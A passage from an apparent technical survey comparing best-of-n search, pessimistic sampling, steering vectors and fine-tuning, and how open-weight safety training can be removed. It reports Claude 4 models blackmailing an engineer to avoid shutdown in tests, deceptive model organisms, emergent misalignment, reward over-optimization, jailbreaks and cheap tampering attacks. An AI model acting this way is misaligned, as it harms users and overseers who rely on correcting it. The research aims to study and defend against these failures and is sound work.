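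Wahi gives a counterexample to the idea that policies farther from the base model are more dangerous. The base model gives three answers equally often, and the reward model overrates one of them. A policy 0.28 nats from the base model gives the overrated answer 15% of the time, while another only 0.013 nats away gives it 40% of the time. Limiting this distance, the KL divergence, can still limit the damage. If the reward model's errors span w points, a policy K nats from the base model can raise the average overestimate by at most w · √(K/2). Two policies with the same K have the same upper limit, but one may be much closer to it.

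*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares image generators by counting how many base-model samples match one sample from a trained model, rather than by KL divergence. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the other was a version trained by reinforcement learning to draw the requested objects, colours and positions, with rewards from an object detector. On 398 new prompts, the base model needed about eight images to match one from the trained model if a perfect judge picked among them. With a practical judge, a model that checks whether each image matches the prompt, best-of-16 was still 9.3 percentage points behind.

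For that figure, each image had to pass two automatic judges. In two checks, people saw gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points. One judge, a detector similar to the training reward, measured a gap almost twice as large as people saw in the first check. The other, which was similar to the picker, measured no gap. An evaluator that shares errors with one method's reward can therefore make that method look better than it is, which makes over-optimization easy to miss.

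### Coverage and pessimistic sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what a search can achieve when its reward model is accurate on ordinary drafts but may be badly wrong on rare ones. They define ε as the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the base model. Suppose that, in the example that opened this section, the dangerous answer deserves −5 but gets 5, and all the other scores are correct. Then ε is only 0.32 points, because the 10-point mistake affects one draft in 1,000. A developer who checked a few hundred ordinary drafts might miss this mistake.

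The result also depends on coverage, which describes how readily the base model produces the answers of some better policy:

coverage = E[ better(y) / base(y) ],

where the average runs over answers y from the better policy. If the two policies are the same, coverage is 1. If the better policy always gives an answer that the base model gives one time in ten, coverage is 10. A high number thus means that good answers are rare.

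Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

R · coverage / n + ε · √n,

where R is the largest possible reward. The first part shrinks as n grows, because more drafts are more likely to include a good answer. The second part grows because best-of-n can multiply any answer's probability by as much as n, so the average squared error of the answers it returns can be n times what it was on ordinary drafts.

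The best n balances the two parts, leaving a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't do better in the worst case, but another method can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate would therefore shrink the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall 100-fold for best-of-n and 1,000-fold for the other method.

The better method is a pessimistic form of sampling. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by

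max(0, (reward − λ)/β),

where λ is set so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward, where the reward-tilted distribution uses an exponential. In practice the system works as follows:

1. Draw n answers, score them, and find the λ that makes the average multiplier equal 1.
2. Go through drafts one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier.
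3. Return the first accepted draft.

For the three ordinary answers about blood-pressure tablets, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, pessimistic sampling gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The tilted distribution gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the two methods steer about equally strongly. They differ much more on the overrated rare answer. At the same β, pessimistic sampling returns it 0.6% of the time when it scores 5 points above the rest and 1.1% when it scores 10 above, while the tilted distribution returns it 13% and 96% of the time.

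Generating more drafts doesn't weaken this protection, because β limits how much the method can multiply any answer's probability, regardless of n. Extra drafts only bring the system closer to its target. The developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on coverage and reward error, which are usually unknown.

Pessimistic sampling comes from replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare answers common. Huang and colleagues note that earlier work had used the same penalty in training, with the same guarantee. They add that the reward-tilted distribution can fail to achieve this guarantee whatever the value of β. On this theory, choosing a better penalty matters more than choosing between training and sampling.

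Their experiments show when it matters in practice. The table gives the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to the base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

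With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than a single unselected draft. With the two strongest, the choice of method made little difference. The comparison slightly favours pessimistic sampling, since Huang and colleagues picked its best β but kept best-of-n at 8,192 drafts.

### When best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion, mainly because they count mistakes differently. Huang and colleagues judge a method by its average true reward, which a disastrous answer lowers far more than a slightly disappointing one. Sriraman and Block judge it by how often its answer beats one from the base model, so a disastrous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as an answer only slightly worse than the base model's.

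Sriraman and Block similarly measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of ordinary drafts that it ranks wrongly. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the reward model ranks a pair wrongly only if exactly one draft is dangerous, so its error is 0.2%. The error is the same whether the model overrates the dangerous answer by 10 points or 500. They argue that this measure suits reward models better, because developers train them on comparisons and best-of-n uses only their rankings.

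Under these assumptions, the loss from reward errors grows with n times the ranking error, and a second term accounts for good answers that the base model rarely produces. With the right n, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only draw and score answers. The earlier negative result doesn't apply here because its worst cases involve rare answers that have a very large effect on average reward but hardly change the win rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate agree, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

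Win rate seems a reasonable measure for an assistant that drafts emails, where the worst answer wastes a minute. It suits the medical assistant less well, because telling someone to double their heart medication is much worse than phrasing good advice clumsily.

Even on win rate, drawing too many drafts causes over-optimization. Sriraman and Block suggest drawing as many as the budget allows and choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction. Even with 10,000 drafts, a system that keeps the top sixteenth returns the dangerous answer about 1.6% of the time, the same as best-of-16. They also prove that pessimistic sampling can do far worse than this simpler rule on win rate.

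### Old errors and new ones

These guarantees apply to one prompt at a time, and both coverage and reward error can change between prompts. A number of drafts that is safe for a question about common tablets may therefore be too many for a question about a dog's medicine. If the reward model misjudges answers to the unfamiliar question, as in the earlier Welsh example, the winning scores could still be as high as usual, so the developer might not notice.

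A trained policy escapes such new scoring errors, but it can carry old ones into new situations. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that learns from data in which longer answers are better, then goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. A policy trained with it may write too much on every subject, including subjects where the reward model would have scored a short answer correctly. (Training can also produce a model that pursues reward as a goal, which is a different problem from copying a bad habit.)

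In image generation, a reward can stop working on new prompts. Of Bhatnagar's 398 prompts, 140 asked for everyday objects that the training reward's detector could not recognise. On these prompts, the trained model could still apply whatever it had learned about composition from other objects. A best-of-n system that used the detector to pick images would have had no sound basis for choosing, and Bhatnagar used the detector this way only on the other 258 prompts.

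The two kinds of error also call for different checks. Developers can look for a trained policy's recurring errors before release, and collect fresh human judgments during training as its answers change. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if their formula holds in each round, updating the reward model with these judgments over k rounds adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. For best-of-n, developers need to know whether the reward model is reliable on prompts that users haven't sent yet, and they can use a smaller n to limit the harm if it isn't.

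Using the same reward model for both training and selection can compound its errors. In the 1-in-1,000 example, training at β = 1 raises the probability of the dangerous answer to 13%. Best-of-16 sampling from the trained policy then returns that answer 89% of the time.

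## Steering and fine-tuning compared on unfamiliar inputs

A steering vector may have different effects on prompts the developer never tried. Over-optimization can't explain these failures, because steering with a vector involves no reward model. Several groups have compared steering and fine-tuning on the same models. Fine-tuning clearly performed better at first, but the gap narrowed once researchers found better ways to train the vectors. Most of these tests used inputs similar to the training data. There is less evidence on unfamiliar inputs, and it suggests that both methods perform worse on them.

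### Prompting first, fine-tuning second

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for making a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in whatever it writes. The tests used 500 concepts and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast.

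The models then answered new instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions per concept and reported the best strength's score on five other instructions.

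| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts a written instruction before the request | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Applies a trained low-rank edit to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Changes every weight | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Adds a trained low-rank correction to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a vector trained both to detect the concept and to steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
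| Difference in means | Adds an extracted vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Supervised steering vector | Adds a vector trained only to steer | 0.04 | 0.02 |

*Each figure averages two sets of concepts, one for each layer the researchers studied. Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts.*

Prompting came out ahead because the larger model was much better at following the written instruction. On the smaller model, LoReFT did as well as prompting.

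Wu, Arora and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations at run time and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their result therefore seems to favour training over extraction more than changing weights over editing activations, although a trained vector came last. They report that this vector was hard to steer with at a standard length, and they exempted it from that requirement, but this evidently didn't help enough.

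The extracted vector was one of the best tools for detecting a concept. It scored a text with the concept higher than one without it about 94% of the time. But a direction that separates two kinds of text is not necessarily a good one for steering.

Goyal and Daumé (2026) object in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that the benchmark also rewards the model for bringing in the concept where it makes no sense, so it barely tests whether steering leaves other behaviour unchanged. For example, a medical assistant that mentioned blood pressure in every reply would score well.

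### Training the vector

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attributed steering's poor performance to the training objective. Earlier methods trained vectors only to make answers with the concept more probable. The new method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training rewards the model for preferring the answer with the concept when the vector is added, and the answer without it when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. The steering strength varies at random during training, so the vector doesn't depend on one exact setting.

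Wu, Yu and colleagues applied the RePS training objective to plain vectors, LoRA and LoReFT with the same training pairs, so their study is one of the cleaner tests of where to change a model. On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat the older objective and considerably narrowed the gap with prompting.

RePS was also used to train interventions to stop models from mentioning a concept. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules, could get round a written instruction but didn't defeat these interventions. This is an advantage over prompting on hostile inputs, since a vector doesn't rely on an instruction that a user can argue against.

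A more radical result came from looking inside LoRA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much of what LoRA adds depends on the input at all. If z is the activation entering a layer and μ is its average over a task's inputs, the correction ΔW adds

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, like a steering vector. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs on 18 models for 17 tasks with known answers and for nine behaviours, such as replying in a given language or returning the last word of the input. They replaced each LoRA's correction with its constant term. This kept 85% of LoRA's gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviours.

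The constant term isn't always necessary, however. On the tasks, removing it and keeping the rest preserved 61% of the gain, so either part alone could produce much of the improvement. On the four behaviours that called for the same style whatever the input, removing it preserved only 33%.

If adding a constant vector is enough, training should be able to learn one directly. The "shift adapter" learns one vector per layer and adds it to every activation there. Averaged over the 17 tasks, models with the shift adapter answered 74.6% of questions correctly, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter used about 40,000 trained parameters, compared with LoRA's 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8%, which probably reflects the shared training settings more than the limits of full fine-tuning.

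Adila and colleagues had found that constant vectors did slightly but noticeably worse, so the exact tie may depend on the tasks. But the gap between trained and extracted vectors was far too large for such details to explain. The table gives the share of new requests on which the model showed the target behaviour, using the best of three extraction methods.

| Kind of behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
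|---|---|---|
| Traits, such as a persona or language | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rules the model already knows, such as copying the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher | 0.83 | 0.23 |

On AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, the shift adapter scored 0.87 and an extracted vector scored 0.21. The vector's score is close to what Wu, Arora and colleagues measured for a similar vector, so the two sets of results are probably roughly comparable. If so, the adapter also beat prompting on that model. But the adapter acts at every layer, while the original benchmark steered at one layer at a time, so some of the improvement may come from the extra layers.

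The range of strengths that work well is fairly narrow. When Gröger and colleagues scaled their trained vectors up and down, the vectors kept at least 90% of their gain between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained strength, but only half at 0.61 or 1.86 times. The vectors were less sensitive to changes in direction. A vector could turn by 34 degrees before losing a tenth of its effect, though it lost that much within 13 degrees when turned towards the vector for a different trait.

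How well a constant vector works also depends on what the base model can already do. The researchers took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B from very early in pretraining, after 9 billion tokens, and trained it to answer in 42 scripts, such as Thai. LoRA succeeded with at least 40 of them and the shift adapter with 7 or 8. At 105 billion tokens, the two methods performed about equally well. So a vector might bring out caution in Welsh if the model can already write competent Welsh, but it's a poor way to teach the model Welsh.

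These tests used new questions from the same tasks. Equal performance on them doesn't rule out differences on other kinds of question, because the change LoRA makes to the activations depends on what those activations are, while a steering vector adds the same change regardless.

### Why some behaviours resist a vector

Extracted vectors are still common because they take little compute and need no gradient training, but their reliability varies a lot between behaviours. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Previous work had found that a vector can steer a model as intended on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular questions.

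The steering vector is the average difference in activations between pairs of contrasting examples. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way as the average. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), most of each difference cancels out in the average, which is (1, 0), and the similarity is only 0.32.

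Something like this could happen to the medical assistant if caution about doses and caution about symptoms corresponded to different directions, because the average might then do little for either. Braun also found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the vector, and concluded that a single straight direction is too crude for some behaviours. Changing the style of the training prompts didn't fix this. Seven styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

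The kind of behaviour matters too. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared extracted vectors with prompts such as "You are [persona description]" for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
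| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but has trouble supplying facts about a person. If so, steering could make the medical assistant more cautious but may not help it know which tablets are dangerous to double. Steered answers were also much less relevant to the question, averaging 44 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 79 for prompting the same model. Developers should probably consider relevance alongside the trait scores.

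The two studies seem to disagree about whether a developer can predict whether steering will work. Bas and Novak found no correlation between how far apart their positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked. But they measured the distance between the groups' averages, whereas Braun measured how well the groups could be told apart. A large distance between averages is not very informative if the examples in each group are scattered widely enough to overlap. The studies also used different tasks, and choosing between two options is easier to steer than writing a whole answer in character.

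### What happens to neighbouring behaviour

Developers usually want to change one behaviour without changing related ones. Goyal and Daumé tested this with over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods, some using trained vectors and others extracted ones, to four safety-trained chat models. The examples used to create the vectors included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing those.

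The intended change carried over well to a separate, harder set of harmless requests, where four of the five methods made every model more willing to help. The models also stayed mostly safe on ordinary harmful requests. But putting jailbreak text in front of the same requests made every model less safe with every method.

| Model | Harmful requests: safety before | Change | With jailbreak text: safety before | Change |
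|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

*Safety runs from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the five steering methods.*

So the push towards helpfulness generalized to new inputs, but the exception for harmful requests did not. Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on the Qwen model's activations. Jailbreak text moves a harmful request into the region that harmless requests occupy, so a vector that raises compliance in that region raises it for both kinds of request.

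Models steered to trust a supplied document over their own memory showed the same pattern. They still answered correctly when there was no document, but irrelevant or misleading text more easily led them to answer wrongly. A hospital might well want to steer its assistant this way so that it follows the latest drug guidance, and testing it without documents wouldn't reveal the problem.

None of this shows that fine-tuning would have done better. The experiment did not include a fine-tuned comparison, and the unsteered models, whose caution came from training, were already much weaker against jailbreaks in three of four cases. A developer who fine-tuned the same models to refuse less could easily find the same overlap.

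### How far a behaviour spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared steering with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

The rates on the two subjects followed a straight line once the researchers converted them to positions on a bell curve. On this scale a rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If z is the converted rate, then

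z on the new subject ≈ α + β · (z on the training subject).

The slope β measures how much misbehaviour on the new subject rises with each unit increase in misbehaviour on the old one. Roughly the same line fitted all five models. Changing a LoRA's rank or adding weight decay, which discourages large weights, mostly moved a model along this line. These settings reduced misbehaviour on new subjects only by making the model learn less.

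Training only some of the layers changed the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained three layers on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 if the layers were near the input and 0.37 if they were near the output. If both lines started from 50% on each subject, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 90% of the time with the layers near the input trained, and 77% with those near the output. The slopes fell in 48 of 50 combinations of model and subjects. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

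They then steered Qwen2.5-14B with vectors taken from a model they had fine-tuned on unsafe advice, trying many layers and strengths. Steering worked best in the middle layers. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth, though the estimates were noisy, especially at layers where steering had little effect. One model and one behaviour aren't enough to rule out a trend.

This design handles strength better than most because the researchers varied it for both methods. They could then compare how far a behaviour spread when both methods produced it at the same level on the original subject, instead of comparing one arbitrary setting with another.

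Developers therefore have at least one practical way to confine a bad habit when fine-tuning. The medical assistant's developer has the opposite aim, because caution learned from questions about tablets should spread to questions about inhalers and dogs. Training the early layers might help, but these experiments taught models bad behaviour, and caution may not spread in the same way.

### Side effects of both methods

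Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that steering can do the same. The researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts, and added that average to the original model's activations.

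Both versions behaved badly on subjects far from programming. The steered one was generally worse, although the fine-tuned one did as badly or worse in some categories. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can carry the greater risk. But their main experiments used a strength of 3, which pushed the activations at the steered layers three times as far as fine-tuning had moved them on average, so a larger effect isn't surprising. It is safer to conclude that a vector from a narrow source can still have broad effects.

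Some methods use steering during training instead. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A developer can subtract such a vector while the model generates text. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait, then removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. Chen and colleagues recommended this method because models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

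Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else preventative steering changes. On one Llama and two Qwen models, MMLU scores and coherence barely changed, but refusals changed a great deal in some cases. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on data that teaches a model to make things up, it complied with 72% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With preventative steering at its highest setting, it complied with 4%. The tendency to make things up changed much less, and still scored 77%.

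Much of this beneficial side effect on safety may simply have reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, and it was not consistent. With the sycophancy vector, the Llama model's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8% to 12%. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on one safety test but worse on another, where its compliance on unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

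The audit also measured ordinary steering at generation time, which brought both traits below 6% on all three models. These rates are far lower than those with preventative steering, but they also started lower, because Tang and colleagues applied ordinary steering to the original chat models. Those models showed the traits 4% to 34% of the time, whereas the fine-tuned models started at 89% or more. They also didn't run the safety tests on ordinary steering, so the audit doesn't show which method has milder side effects.

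### What the comparisons hold equal

A fair comparison would give both methods the same examples, tune the strength of each with equal care, and measure the compute each needs to run. The experiments vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Comparison | Training data | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, Arora and colleagues: many methods | Shared pool, but fine-tuning used only the answers with the concept | Steering got the best of 14 settings, fine-tuning had one |
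| Wu, Yu and colleagues: vector, LoRA and LoReFT | Same pairs and objective | Varied during training for all three |
| Gröger and colleagues: shift adapter and LoRA | Same training protocol | Set by training for both |
| Mukherjee and colleagues: spread between subjects | Vectors came from a fine-tuned model | Varied for both |
| Cao and colleagues: emergent misalignment | Vectors came from the fine-tuned model | Steering fixed at three times the average change |
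| Tang and colleagues: persona vectors | Only preventative steering involved fine-tuning | Same range of settings, different starting models |

Steering comes closest to fine-tuning in the comparisons that best match the two methods on data and strength. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Xu and colleagues' finding that vectors trained by gradient descent come much closer to fine-tuning than extracted vectors do.

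None of the six comparisons controls for the resources each method uses. A steering vector adds almost no compute to each answer, so the main differences are in preparation. An extracted vector needs a few hundred examples and no training run, while a shift adapter needs a training run much like LoRA's. The six comparisons also exclude best-of-n and guided decoding, so they test fixed interventions but not search. Karan and Du's programming results, in which a sampler did better than a model trained on mathematics, are closer to a test of search on unfamiliar problems, although the two systems had different rewards.

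### Training can be narrow too

How well a fine-tuned behaviour carries over to unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the training examples, and also on the training method, so fine-tuning does not set a single standard for steering to meet. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF held up better on new inputs than supervised fine-tuning did, particularly when the inputs were far from the training data, though it made the answers less varied.

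The clearest recent case is Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional tests where they worked as agents with access to tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do in a dramatic story. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

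The argument about amortized optimization predicts this failure, in which a policy drifts back towards its base model on inputs that training left out. The obvious fix is to train on inputs like those. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, with about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests.

| Training data | Misaligned behaviour on the tests |
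|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |

Showing the model what to do helped surprisingly little until the answers also gave reasons. Even then, the model did no better on a separate automated audit of its conduct. The developer therefore loses a useful warning sign while most of the problem remains.

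Training worked better with a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats matched the result from about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model did better on the separate audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic has set for it, the rate of misaligned behaviour went back up to 19%.

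Training on documents about those principles, together with stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues report that such improvements survived later reinforcement learning. They didn't compare these methods with steering. It would be worth testing whether a vector extracted from near-copies of the test is just as narrow as the first training set, and whether one extracted from ethical advice carries over just as well.

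In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of techniques for making dishonest models tell the truth and for catching their lies. It used 32 test models, each built to be dishonest in some way, according to the round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. On the face of it, the training generalized well, since the examples didn't target the particular lies.

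Some of that gain may not be real. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* examines test models that secretly follow a hidden instruction and deny it. After honesty training, such a model often stopped following the instruction but claimed that it did follow it. A researcher who measured only these admissions would count them as new honesty, even though the training had removed the behaviour the model was supposed to admit. Steering could have the same effect, so anyone comparing steering and fine-tuning on honesty needs to check that the hidden behaviour is still there.

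## Who can remove the behaviour once the weights are public

The comparisons of steering and fine-tuning assumed that whoever ran the model left the method in place, which is reasonable while the developer runs the model. But a hospital that downloads the medical assistant chooses what software surrounds the model, and it can change the weights too.

### Three kinds of access

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list seven levels of access in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Three cases matter most for the stability of a behaviour: the developer can serve the model itself, serve it and let customers fine-tune it, or publish the weights.

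| Access | Inference-time layer, such as best-of-n | Trained caution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serves the model | Runs on every request | Present on every request |
| Customers can also fine-tune it | Still runs, but on a changed model | The customer's data may weaken it |
| Anyone can download the weights | Runs only if the user sets it up | Present until someone removes or overrides it |

While the developer serves the model, users can't remove either kind of caution. They can only look for prompts that get round it.

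Fine-tuning access can make the inference-time layer more durable than the trained behaviour. Suppose the hospital sends its specialist records to the developer's service to train its own version of the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. The developer still runs best-of-n on the result, and the hospital can't switch it off, but the drafts now come from the altered model. If the share of cautious drafts falls from one in twenty to one in two hundred, the chance that a set of sixteen includes at least one cautious draft falls from 56% to about 8%.

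Because the developer controls the training here, it can also screen the customer's data, limit how far training moves the model, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, point out that nobody can enforce the last two defences on downloaded weights. They also cite work in which training data passed a service's checks and still weakened the model's safeguards.

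Once the weights are public, anyone who runs the model can leave out the inference-time layer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable. A reward model or a steering vector is also trivial to disable. A user can also lose these parts by accident. If the hospital loads the weights into its usual software, which generates one answer and shows it, the model keeps its trained caution but runs without best-of-n.

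Someone who wants to remove that caution usually has to modify the model. They could also leave the weights alone and shift the activations, since steering can suppress trained behaviour as well as add to it. Hossain and colleagues tested one attack on the activations, which had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Attacks that changed the weights did much more damage.

### How much effort removal takes

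Researchers often measure tamper resistance by how many training steps an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps have repeatedly been enough to undo ordinary safety training and methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Papers on special defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more, but when other researchers tested these defences, the best held for several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may not be much of a barrier, because that much training can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

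Claims about a defence and later retests of it differ partly because its inventors choose which attacks to try. For their benchmark, TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully the tampered model complied with harmful requests. They considered only settings that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker has little use for a compliant model that has lost its abilities.

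Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B with special defences. The defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Another defence, CRL, barely changed the worst score. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, after which the compliance score averaged 0.26 instead of 0.35. So a defence may be worth having against accidents even if it fails against attackers. (The accidental damage is probably overstated, since the search picked the training settings that did the most harm.)

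Defences also did better against a weak attacker. With carefully tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the compliance score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and used few harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences in this way, and both left scores of 0.82 or higher against a full-strength attack. In a smaller test, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

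Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, and for them the trained behaviour persists by default. That is an advantage over an inference-time layer, which they would have to install. But once one person has removed the trained behaviour and shared the result, anyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

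### Why trained caution may be shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed one hypothesis that would explain why a little further training can undo safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 5.4% of the time when they made every answer begin with "I cannot fulfill", with no change to the weights. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by supplying the opening.

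Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model at each token of harmful answers. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. So if an answer opens without a refusal, the chat model continues much as the base model would. Later training can undo the chat model's caution by changing little more than those opening tokens.

The reward-tilted distribution doesn't have this weakness, because its next-token rule also applies after bad openings. Suppose the medical assistant has already written "Double the dose", after which the base model would correct itself 5% of the time. If the corrected answer has a reward of 2 and the uncorrected one has a reward of 0, the target at β = 0.5 makes the correction 74% likely, so a good enough sampler would usually produce it.

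A trained policy may never learn to make that correction. In RLHF it learns from its own answers, which hardly ever begin with "Double" once it has learned to open them cautiously. The examples people write for supervised fine-tuning rarely start badly and then recover. When Qi and colleagues added such examples to the training data, the model became more robust against several exploits. They also found that the effects of safety training lasted longer if later fine-tuning could not change the opening tokens much, though only someone who controls that fine-tuning can impose the limit.

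Later work mostly supports this diagnosis. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, supervised fine-tuning and a common method of training directly on preference pairs concentrate their changes on early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence everything after them.

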